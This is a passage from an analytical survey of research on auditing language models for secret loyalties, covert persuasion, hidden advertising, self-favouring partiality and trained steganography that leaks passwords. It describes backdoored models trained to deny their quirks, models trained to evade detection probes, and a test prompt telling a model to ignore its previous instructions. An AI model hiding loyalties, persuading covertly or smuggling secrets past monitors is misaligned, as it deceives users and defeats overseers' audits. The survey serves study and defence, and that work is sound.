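| 3 | Weights and training data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Queries only | More than 70 | No |

The interpretability tools were sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often name. A researcher on Team 1 used one to find the planted documents in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning would also have turned them up with the right search phrase.

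Team 3 is the most useful comparison with Team 4, because in practice it never used the weights. One of its two routes to the answer began with queries. The team wrote the start of some private notes for the model, had it continue them hundreds of times, and noticed that the continuations often mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. It could then search the training data for those words. Team 4 had no training data to search. It saw much odd behaviour but couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to do each odd thing, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

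Marks and colleagues believe that queries alone could have been enough, since the model will list all 52 tastes if someone asks about the Oxford study by name. Team 4's failure doesn't prove them wrong. It was a single team from outside the company, and it had one day instead of two for the last part of the exercise. The planted documents also stated the secret outright, which made it unusually easy to find for anyone who could read them.

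However, this model's quirks appeared in everyday conversation. The models trained to favour the politician show no bias until the right user talks to them, so an auditor who can only query them should find the problem even harder to detect.

### Newer audits, with more models and more false alarms

Testing a single model gives limited evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All 56 were also trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right.

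Using only chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It uses a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continues outside the chat format, so it still needs only black-box access. Tools that read the model's internals did worse, which is a reason to doubt that access to the weights will settle the matter. The hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. For this group, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

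These success rates don't penalise wrong guesses, and the agent got ten guesses, so *AuditBench*'s headline figures can't show how often it would accuse a sound model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports how often an automated auditor did so. The auditor read 50 answers from a Llama model that had not been trained to have a quirk, and had to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. With two of the prompts used to question the model, the auditor correctly concluded about half the time that there was no quirk. With a prompt that forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor was right only 8% of the time, and it usually reported a secret goal of keeping users engaged.

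### How serious, and how easy to find?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should give the problem priority. Its authors include Lamerton and Roger, whose experiment is part of its evidence. The paper calls the threat serious largely because of where models are now used. Its summary mentions classified military networks, national laboratories and the development of next-generation AI, where a model with a secret loyalty might pass it on to its successor.

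*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives three conditions for such a model to be dangerous. The attacker has to instil the loyalty they intended, the model has to hide it from its developer, and the model has to be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. The post's author thinks the first condition is met or nearly so, expects the third to be met once AI can carry out AI research by itself, and is least sure about the second. The models trained to favour the politician are evidence that the first condition can be met. Their evidence on the second is mixed, since they hid the loyalty well under questioning but a cheap monitor detected it in their training data. The most ambitious thing they did was encourage extremists who had already made their views plain, so they are poor evidence about a model that plots on its own initiative.

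The argument that secret loyalties are "addressable" starts with the point that a loyalty needs a principal. The number of candidates is limited, so an auditor can check them one by one. The same post counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and AI executives, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included.

Joe Kwon, the position paper's first author, accepts the list but warns in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that each check takes substantial resources. Using Lamerton and Roger's figures, running 20 Petri audits for each combination of 25 principals and, say, 100 possible conditions would take 50,000 audits, and 2,000 principals would take four million. A sound model would also have a 22% chance of failing at least one of 25 principals' tests if each test had a 1% false-positive rate. I therefore think the short list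 helps an auditor who suspects a particular principal much more than one doing a general sweep.

People also disagree about how much training a loyalty takes. Kwon expects it to need far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which would give monitors more to find. A commenter on the post strongly disagrees, arguing that a model already has information about the Chinese Communist Party, its aims and how a loyal agent would behave, so a little training should be enough to make it act as one. Lamerton and Roger's results seem to favour Kwon, since the same 7-billion-parameter model learned a fixed-phrase backdoor from fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000. But the loyalty training also had to override the model's training against encouraging violence and teach it to tell real cases from near misses. A loyalty that only tilts advice about suppliers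 might need much less data, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Optimists also propose having models from different companies check one another, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. This could work when several models can advise on the same question. But the check can't detect anything until the activation condition occurs, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* itself predicts that one company will probably get so far ahead that no other company's model can check its model.

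*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an attacker who tampers with training leaves traces in logs and data, and that fear of punishment may deter some attackers. But an attacker who knows which audits are coming can keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Loyalties might also arise by accident, as Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's views may have.

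Who does the auditing also matters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that the US agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has little reason to look for a loyalty to itself. It recommends that Congress set up its own evaluator, with enough access to test the models properly. Independent researchers could start on the commercial models now, but most of them would be in Team 4's position.

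## Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, and experiments with hidden advertising

Unlike the models trained to favour a politician, which never had ordinary users, a product on sale has many, and one of them may find something that no auditor thought to test. This happened with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025.

### How users found the searches

Grok 4 works through a question in steps and displays them, along with any searches it makes. Within two days, several users of the social network X had posted examples in which Grok searched for Musk's opinion. Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and answered "Israel".

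Nothing in that one word pointed to Musk, so a user who read only the answer would have missed the connection. Other answers revealed more. When TechCrunch asked about US immigration, the reply included a section on its "alignment with xAI Founder's views", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. The researcher Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views, as MacRumors reported in *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

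Nobody established how often this happened in ordinary use. Tests by the news agency AFP, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, found that Grok consulted Musk's views only on certain questions and left him out of most answers. Willison cites a user who asked the same one-word question and saw Grok search for its own past statements instead, then answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long answer with a comparison table. All these testers already knew what they were looking for, so their results can't be used to estimate a rate.

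Asking Grok outright was no help. It told AFP that looking up Musk's posts was "not a default or mandated step".

The displayed steps count as outputs because they reach the user, but the provider decides whether to display them. If xAI had hidden them, most users would have seen only an opinion that Musk shares with millions of other people.

### Intended or accidental?

xAI's first response was a comment in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the comment appeared by 13 July and said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Two days later xAI gave its explanation: when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had built it, and so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The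 company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

Willison had guessed at much the same cause before xAI spoke. Grok would repeat its system prompt to anyone who asked, and the prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides but no mention of Musk. The effect of rewording the question is also consistent with that cause, since "who should one support" isn't a question about Grok's own opinion. And the searches were visible, which a company would have had good reason to avoid if it wanted its model to defer to Musk in secret.

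The case for intent rests mostly on xAI's record. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) cite an earlier admission by xAI's head of engineering that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to exclude sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A clean system prompt also doesn't rule out deliberate training, and The Decoder notes that xAI had published no technical account of how it trained Grok 4.

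The accidental explanation seems more likely, and it is testable. If the habit comes from reasoning about who owns the model, telling the same model that another company built it should make it search for that company's owner instead. If it kept searching for Musk, xAI's explanation would be less plausible, though Musk's prominence in the training data could still be the cause.

Researchers who have the instructions can sometimes trace a slant to its source. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that the claims Grok generated as context on abortion leaned pro-life. When the researchers removed guidelines from Grok's instructions one at a time, removing one of them made the bias statistically undetectable. That identifies the cause of the slant, but whoever wrote the guideline may not have foreseen its effect.

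### What shoppers notice

Users noticed Grok's searches for Musk's opinions because the searches named him. Advertising written into an answer carries no such sign unless the company labels it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, but placed them below the answers and labeled them, according to *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026). Several experiments have tested advertising hidden within answers.

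In an early experiment, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests and worked matching products into its replies. They divided 179 people into six groups. Each group used one of two OpenAI models, with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Between 67% and 88% of those who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it.

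With the better model, GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without any. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Many called the chatbot manipulative once they learned about the advertising. The groups had only about 30 people each, and nobody had to buy anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such advertisements affect people's choices.

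In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

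| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When asked whether they had noticed any bias, 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot said yes, as did 14.6% of those who used the chatbot that hid its purpose. The 14.6% is weak evidence that people detected the hidden promotion, because the published scores imply that about 12% of people using the search page and about 10% of those using the neutral chatbot also reported bias. Every condition contained some promotion, so the experiment can't show how many people would suspect an assistant that promoted nothing.

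People's memories of what they saw are also unreliable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 participants reported seeing a label that said they were talking to an AI, although nobody had shown them one.

The participants in the book experiment didn't regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in each group that had met a persuasive chatbot. The stakes were low, however. A randomly sponsored novel may be nearly as good as another, but the mistake could be much more expensive when choosing a cloud vendor.

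Warnings and labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* did find that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive in conversations about public policy, but people may be quicker to resist persuasion on that subject than when choosing a novel.

A user can also counter hidden advertising without detecting it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens, removed the tilt towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. This may work because a table leaves less room for what appears in Salvi and colleagues' transcripts, where persuasive chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one and attached caveats to the alternatives.

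### Eight weeks of covert argument

Shoppers ask a chatbot for recommendations, but the chatbot tested in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) had to wait for its subject to come up. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, had people use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic fitted. The other two groups used the normal assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

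The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

Participants given the covert version were only slightly more suspicious of it. On a five-point scale, they agreed 0.13 points more than the control group that it was "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points more that it "felt biased". They trusted it as much as the control group did and used it about as often, but were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a person from the covert group would agree more strongly than a person from the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them about 54% of the time. No difference would give 50%, so one user's suspicion is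 almost useless as evidence.

The researchers had told participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more alert. But a second model removed closing paragraphs in which the argument looked forced, so participants never saw some of the clumsiest attempts.

The small effect shouldn't reassure someone who asks an assistant which supplier to choose, because a hidden slant has more opportunity when the user brings up the subject. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. In an earlier trial on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly argued for social media's benefits. It moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, five times the effect in the basic income trial.

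### What many conversations show together

A user of the covert version might see one remark in favour of basic income in eight weeks, which would not seem strange in a conversation about jobs. But the assistant argued its assigned side at least once with 44.4% of the covert group, while the normal assistant argued against the user's view with only 0.9% of the other users. An auditor who had the full transcripts of 12 users and flagged the assistant if two or more contained such an argument would miss the covert version about 1% of the time and wrongly flag the normal one about 0.5% of the time. The auditor would need about 2,900 users in each group to do as well using only people's ratings of how persuasive the chatbot seemed.

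The same holds for the bookshop experiment, where 41% of the chatbot's users chose from the sponsored fifth of the books, though about 85% of users did not notice its hidden purpose. An auditor who knew which books were sponsored could distinguish 41% from the 20% expected by chance with about 100 customers, keeping the rates of false alarms and misses to 1% each.

In both cases the auditor has to know which topic or sponsor to look for and whose conversations to compare. Velez and colleagues expect independent audits of replies to catch covert persuasion, but their chatbot pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other. Much of the slant would have canceled out for an auditor who only averaged the chatbot's opinions. Counting how often the topic came up would have worked better.

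Finke and Casper looked for a slant that users of commercial models might encounter every day. They gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, asked 25 kinds of question about them, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. One of the stories was about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. When asked whether the story was a reason to change anything in dealing with xAI, the newer Grok 4.3 recommended no changes and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk". This was one of the most slanted answers in the experiment, but read on its own it is a defensible opinion.

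The slant shows only against two comparisons: how the same model discusses other companies' scandals, and how other companies' models discuss xAI's. In simplified form, with "home" meaning the company that made the model:

partiality = (own model on home stories − own model on other stories) − (other models on home stories − other models on other stories)

The second bracket corrects for cases where a company's scandals are milder than its rivals', which would make the first bracket misleading on its own. A score of 1 would mean total praise for the home company and total condemnation of the rest. The xAI models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable partiality.

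Like Grok's searches, the scores don't establish the cause. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its model to protect the company, that it might do this by accident (for instance by training on its employees' writing), or that the model might develop the tendency by itself. The newest models from the four companies whose models showed partiality were the least partial. This could be progress, or the models could have recognised that they were being tested.

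### Swapping the names

A customer who suspects that an assistant favours company A over company B can run a smaller test. The customer writes two supplier descriptions of about equal quality, labels one A and the other B, and asks the assistant for a recommendation. The customer then swaps the names, changes nothing else, and asks again in a separate conversation. An assistant that judges by the descriptions will recommend the other company the second time, while one that favours A will tend to recommend A both times.

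One pair proves little, because answers vary even when the prompt doesn't. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a proposed standard for testing brand recommendations, notes that this happens even at a low temperature setting. The customer therefore repeats the test with many descriptions and counts the pairs in which the assistant chose A both times (a) and B both times (b). If the names make no difference, a and b should be about equal, and the test statistic is

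z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

If the assistant picks A 60% of the time whatever the description, then in 200 pairs *a* would be about 72 and *b* about 32, so *z* would be about 3.9. Chance alone produces a gap that large about once in 10,000 tests.

But a working assistant may also favour a name. Chu and Hou gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A name-swap test would have flagged all three models, although the most likely explanation is that their training data mentioned the real brand and not the others.

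However, this preference was easily offset, since an invented brand won about half the time once its rating was 0.075 stars higher. This suggests giving the more famous company a small handicap, chosen so that a reference assistant picks each company about equally often. Otherwise the famous company may win every time with or without a sponsor, and the test couldn't detect any extra favour. A product's position in the list also mattered more than its brand, so the test needs to present each pair in both orders.

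The customer then compares the assistant's a and b with those from another company's assistant, or with results for an equally well-known rival of A. Even a clear difference does not show whether A paid for it. The test will also miss a preference that appears only with a rare trigger, like that of the models trained to favour a politician, unless the questions happen to contain the trigger. If the companies are real, the invented descriptions may also contradict the assistant's training data or what it finds on the web.

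Running the test on both the customer's account and a fresh one can help locate the fault. If the preference for A disappears on the fresh account, it probably comes from a saved memory, a plug-in or some other part of the customer's set-up.

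## Models trained to hide a secret in ordinary text

Swapping company names can expose an assistant that favours one of them, but not an assistant that gives fair advice and leaks the user's secrets through its choice of words. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can learn to leak secrets this way. The attacker doesn't have to control the server that runs the model, because the behaviour is in the model's weights.

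In one scenario, an attacker trains an openly available model to hide secrets in its writing and posts it on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, as a tool for a task such as answering email. A company downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, perhaps to avoid sending confidential documents to an outside provider. An employee gives the model some internal notes that include a password and asks it to draft a reply to a customer. The customer is the attacker, who works out the password from the wording of the reply. A press release or company report would also work, since the attacker only needs to read something the model wrote while the password was in its prompt.

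A four-word reply is enough to show the principle. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 15, which takes four bits, and the attacker has this list:

| Bit | First word | Second word | Third word | Fourth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Great | idea | start | soon |
| 1 | Good | plan | begin | today |

The model writes "Good plan, start today" to send the number 13, which is 1101 in binary. The sentences for the other 15 numbers mean much the same, and none looks odd to somebody without the list that matches sentences to numbers.

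Real replies use too many different words for a list of pairs to cover, so Meier and colleagues divided all the tokens in the model's vocabulary into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. If the most natural next word belongs to the wrong group, the model has to choose another, and some of the substitutes read badly.

### How often the secret got through

Each secret was a string of four lower-case letters, encoded as 32 bits. Meier and colleagues report that an attacker could recover the secrets with 87% accuracy from one reply and over 97% accuracy by majority vote across three replies.

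A Llama model with 8 billion parameters conveyed the whole secret in 87% of its replies. A Ministral model of the same size did so in 78%, which rose to 97% when the attacker took a majority vote across three replies. For each of the 32 positions, the attacker keeps the value that appears in at least two of the replies. If each reply gets 4% of its bits wrong and the errors are independent, the vote gets only about 0.5% wrong. But the attacker needs three replies written with the same secret in the model's prompt.

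The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The 87% is for new secrets in prompts the model had seen in training, and with new prompts the figure fell to 56%. Each prompt also labelled the secret "Key". Changing the label to "Password" made little difference, but putting unrelated text on both sides of the secret reduced the Llama model's share of correct bits from 99% to 79%. At that rate, about seven of the 32 bits are wrong, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. A password in the middle of a long document would therefore be much harder to steal than the headline figures suggest.

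The training also lowered the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models' scores on a benchmark of following precise instructions by 14 to 56 percentage points. Replies became shorter too, with Llama's average falling from 235 tokens to about 146. A company that tested the model before using it could notice both changes, but would probably conclude that the model was poor rather than trained to hide secrets.

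### What readers noticed

Meier and colleagues asked people to spot the altered models' replies. Three judges compared 100 pairs of replies and picked the altered model's reply from each. Another three looked at 200 single replies, half of them from the altered model, without knowing how many were altered. All six worked in the researchers' own university group and had experience in linguistics or language technology. The results below are majority verdicts, and the ranges cover five altered models.

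| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the altered reply from a pair | 86–92% correct |
| Classify a single reply | 79–90% correct |
| Altered single replies that the judges caught | 61–83% |
| Sound single replies that the judges flagged by mistake | 1–3% |

The judges mostly noticed misspellings and strange capital letters, which tended to appear when the right word was in the wrong group. Names were especially prone to this.

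Meier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their models "can evade human detection", because the judges knew that some replies came from an altered model, whereas an ordinary user would blame a spelling mistake on the model's quality. This is probably true of users but doesn't apply to an auditor, who can also read more than one reply. At the worst rates in the table, 61% detection and 3% false positives, a panel of judges that read ten replies and flagged the model when at least three looked altered would catch about 99% of altered models and wrongly flag about 0.3% of sound ones. This assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, which would not hold for a sound model that often misspells names.

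Software could do the same job on a larger scale, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) found that most detection methods have not yet been adapted to large language models, while most methods of generating hidden messages can be. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) describes one of the newer detectors, which reads only the prompt and the reply. Two small language models measure how likely each word of the reply was, and a simple classifier combines these measurements with a few others. Dimgba and Williams tested the detector on 104 replies, each in a clean version and in three versions with a hidden message.

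| Version of the reply | Flagged at the strict setting |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1 of 104 |
| Message in the choice of tokens | 51 of 104 |
| Message in the choice of synonyms | 1 of 104 |
| Message in invisible characters | 104 of 104 |

At its strict setting, the detector flagged replies with hidden synonyms no more often than clean ones. But the synonyms carried only one to four bits per reply, so a 32-bit secret would take at least eight replies. A looser setting caught all the token-choice messages and about two-thirds of the synonym messages, but it also flagged 35 of the 104 clean replies. The strict setting flagged only one of the 104 (0.96%), though its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

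Dimgba and Williams used software to insert their messages, either while the reply was being written or afterwards. Their results therefore don't show how well the detector would work on a model like Meier and colleagues', which has learned to hide messages itself.

### Three things an auditor might want to know

A strange reply is a reason to investigate the model further. The auditor may want to know whether somebody has changed the model, whether a secret in the prompt affects the reply, or what the hidden message is, and each question requires different access.

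| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Has somebody changed the model? | Replies from the suspect model and from the original. Access to both models' token probabilities makes the test much faster. |
| Does a secret in the prompt affect the reply? | The ability to plant secrets in prompts, and the original model for comparison. The best-tested method also needs both models' internal activity. |
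| What is the hidden message? | The replies and the attacker's code, or enough replies with known messages to work out the code. |

### Why a changed model may be harmless

One way to look for hidden messages is to measure how much a model's outputs differ from those of the model it was built from. The main objection to this method in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) is that harmless training also changes the outputs. For example, a company that downloads a model for answering email expects it to write differently from the general-purpose model it was built from.

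The usual measures are KL divergence and perplexity. Perplexity describes how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

Westphal and colleagues worked out the smallest shift that hiding a message requires if the software always picks the most likely word. Suppose the original model gives "good" a probability of 50%, "fine" 30% and all other words 20%. The next bit requires "fine". The altered model only has to bring the two words level, at about 40% each, with "fine" very slightly ahead. The divergence from the original is then

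D = ln(1/Z), where Z = 2√(0.5 × 0.3) + 0.2 ≈ 0.974

or about 0.026 nats. With two groups of words, the most likely word is already in the right group half the time, so the average is about 0.013 nats per token. Perplexity gives the auditor no more help. In the best case for the attacker, the altered model's perplexity on the original's choice of words never needs to exceed 2, however many bits each word carries.

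An auditor who could read both models' token probabilities would need only about 350 tokens to notice a divergence of 0.013, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. But retraining a model to write emails could easily produce a divergence that large, so the divergence alone wouldn't show that a model had been trained to hide a secret.

This calculation assumes conditions that favor the attacker. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, as most chat products do, a near tie between "good" and "fine" sends the wrong bit about half the time. To work reliably under those conditions, a model has to shift its probabilities further. The models that Westphal and colleagues trained showed larger increases in divergence and perplexity, though most were within the range that earlier work had found after heavy fine-tuning. An auditor might be able to identify a compromised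 model by comparing it with a harmless one trained for the same job, but few auditors would have a harmless one to compare.

### Reading the message

Decoding the message would settle the matter, since harmless training doesn't cause a model to spell out passwords. Westphal and colleagues call the ease of doing this *payload recoverability*, where the payload is the hidden message. It has two parts. An analyst without the attacker's key first tries to work out the hidden bits *b* from the tokens *O* of the reply, and then the secret *S* from the bits:

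R(bits) = the highest accuracy of any classifier h that predicts b from O

R(secret) = the highest accuracy of any classifier g that predicts S from h(O)

Guessing gets 50% of the bits right. The researchers tried a few standard types of classifier and took the best result, so a more skilled analyst might do better.

Meier and colleagues' scheme scored 100% on both measures. It assigned tokens to groups by a simple fixed rule and stored letters in the standard computer encoding, and a classifier learned both the rule and the encoding from examples. Westphal and colleagues then built variants in which the groups depended on a secret random number. Their classifiers recovered less from these variants, although the attacker, who knew the number, could still read the message.

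The classifiers learned from replies whose hidden bits the researchers already knew. An auditor who suspects a particular model could collect similar examples without access to the weights, by planting secrets in its prompts and recording the replies. But the auditor would have to guess how the scheme turns letters into bits, or have the classifier predict the letters directly from the reply's words. If the classifier fails, the model may still be hiding something in a code that needs more examples to break.

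### Showing that the secret affects the reply

An auditor who can't read the hidden message may still be able to show that there is one. The simplest approach resembles the name-swap test. The auditor asks the same question many times with one password planted in the prompt, then many times with another. In all the schemes described so far, the password determines which group each word comes from. Wherever the two passwords lead to different groups, the two sets of replies should therefore contain almost entirely different words, which the auditor can check without knowing what the groups are.

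A planted secret may affect an ordinary model's replies too, so the original model needs the same test. The test prompts must also resemble those in which the model hides secrets. Neither *TrojanStego* nor the paper by Westphal and colleagues includes such a test, and the latter leaves detection from outputs alone as an open problem.

The researchers instead examined the models' internal activity using probes, which are small statistical models trained to predict information from that activity. They planted 1,000 four-letter secrets in prompts, trained the probes on 800 and tested them on the other 200. The probes recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the altered models than in the base models, which are the same models before they were trained to hide secrets. In most cases, probes on an altered model's last layer identified 95% to 100% of the hidden bits, compared with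 about 60% in the base model.

The secret is in the base models' prompt, so it leaves some trace in their internal activity. The 60% therefore doesn't mean that these models hide messages, and a probe's score means little without a base model to compare it with.

An auditor has to know the attacker's code to train a probe on the hidden bits. Westphal and colleagues therefore also trained probes to predict the planted secret directly, as a list of numbers that represents its letters. They scored the predictions by cosine similarity, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. For one Llama model, the score was 0.18 before the model was trained to hide secrets and 0.51 afterward. They also scrambled some messages so thoroughly that even the attacker couldn't decode them. Probes still scored higher on the altered models than on the base models, except for one Ministral model with all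 its weights retrained.

These probes need the weights of both models, which customers of a commercial assistant don't have. The company in Meier and colleagues' scenario downloaded the model and can usually download the original too, so the people most exposed to this attack can usually test for it.

### Better test questions

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues repeated the test in *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026) on altered versions of five models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The altered versions scored 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points lower on average across six benchmarks, a much smaller loss than in most of the earlier altered models. Two kinds of probe each missed one of the five, but together they flagged all of them.

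The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it would wrongly flag the base model 5% of the time. They counted a model as detected only if its score was above the threshold in every layer they checked, which should make false alarms even rarer. But the 5% rate is for unmodified models, and a company needs to know how often the probes would wrongly flag a model that somebody had harmlessly retrained to write email.

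An attacker can also train a model to evade probes, and the researchers produced versions of all five that both kinds of probe missed.

They then detected these versions again by changing the test questions. In the evasive models, the trace of the secret depended on the prompt's wording as well as on the secret, so a probe given 2,000 differently worded prompts found no consistent pattern. It is like a person reporting coin tosses who says "yes" for heads on odd-numbered days and "yes" for tails on even-numbered days. Someone who collects the answers without the dates can't tell how the coin landed, but someone who looks only at the answers from odd-numbered days can work out every toss on those days.

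The researchers therefore kept the sentence the same and varied only the topic, in questions like "Can you help me plan my holiday?" The evasive models' scores rose as more of these questions replaced the varied prompts. Once most of the prompts were of this kind, both kinds of probe could distinguish all five models from their base versions. The models still hid the full secret in 52% to 77% of their replies, about as often as before, so the new questions exposed the hidden messages without disrupting them.

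The test also depends on questions that vary enough to keep the base model's score low. When the researchers used one identical prompt and changed only the secret, the probes could recover much of the secret even from the base models.

None of these five models had been trained to pass the new test, so it may work less well on a model whose maker expects it. The secrets were also only four characters long and appeared in the test prompts in the same form as in training. An auditor who didn't know which kind of secret a model was trained to hide might plant the wrong kind and detect nothing.

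### Destroying the message unread

A company that only wants to keep its passwords safe can skip detection and have a second, trusted model reword every reply before it goes out. When Dimgba and Williams reworded all their replies, they prevented full recovery of all 104 token-choice messages and 103 of the 104 synonym messages. When they reworded only the replies that the strict detector had flagged, they stopped 51 of the token-choice messages and one of the synonym messages, because the detector missed most of the messages.

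Removing the secret from a reply by Meier and colleagues' models takes thorough rewording, which can introduce mistakes into correct text. Replacing a word changes the hidden bit it carries only half the time. Adding or removing a word disrupts everything after it, but the models repeat the secret throughout the reply, so an attacker may still find an intact copy. Mathew and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in Plain Text* that neither monitoring outputs nor paraphrasing fully prevents models from passing hidden messages to one another.

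The company can also retrain the model on ordinary examples. After about 1,500 of these, the share of the secret's bits that the attacker recovered correctly from Meier and colleagues' models fell from 96% to 65%, and the attacker could no longer recover any complete secret. After 7,000, the attacker did no better than guessing. The examples came from the same collection of prompts used to train the models to hide secrets, so a company with different data might need more.

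## Uncompromised assistants that give away what they were told to keep

Meier and colleagues trained their models to hide passwords in ordinary replies. An uncompromised assistant can also give away a secret through its replies, even while it refuses every request to reveal it. An auditor who can work out a planted secret from an assistant's outputs therefore can't conclude from that alone that the assistant is compromised.

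Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured such leaks in eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They then asked for unrelated things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. When they asked for the secret outright, sometimes telling the model to ignore all its previous instructions, the models refused all 160 times.

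### The guessing game

The test is a game in which a challenger puts a secret in the model's prompt. An adversary then sends the model a fixed number of ordinary requests and tries to guess the secret from the text of the replies alone. The adversary can practise beforehand on the same public model by planting other secrets and studying how the replies change.

If the adversary knew how likely each reply was under each possible secret, the best strategy would be to pick the secret that makes the observed replies most likely:

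guess = the s that maximises P(r₁ | p₁, s) × P(r₂ | p₂, s) × …

Here p₁ is the first request, r₁ is the reply to it, and s is a possible secret. Nobody can list these probabilities for every possible reply, so the researchers trained small language models, called decoders, to read a reply and predict the digits of the secret. They trained each decoder on the replies of one commercial model.

For each model and each length of secret, the researchers drew 1,000 random secrets and collected ten replies per secret to each request. They set aside a tenth of the secrets for testing. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right, and a whole N-digit number right once in 10^N tries. As a check, they trained decoders on replies with shuffled labels, and these did almost no better than guessing.

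| Digits in the secret | Chance of guessing it | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% for six models, 99% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for GPT-5.4 nano |
| 2 | 1% | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
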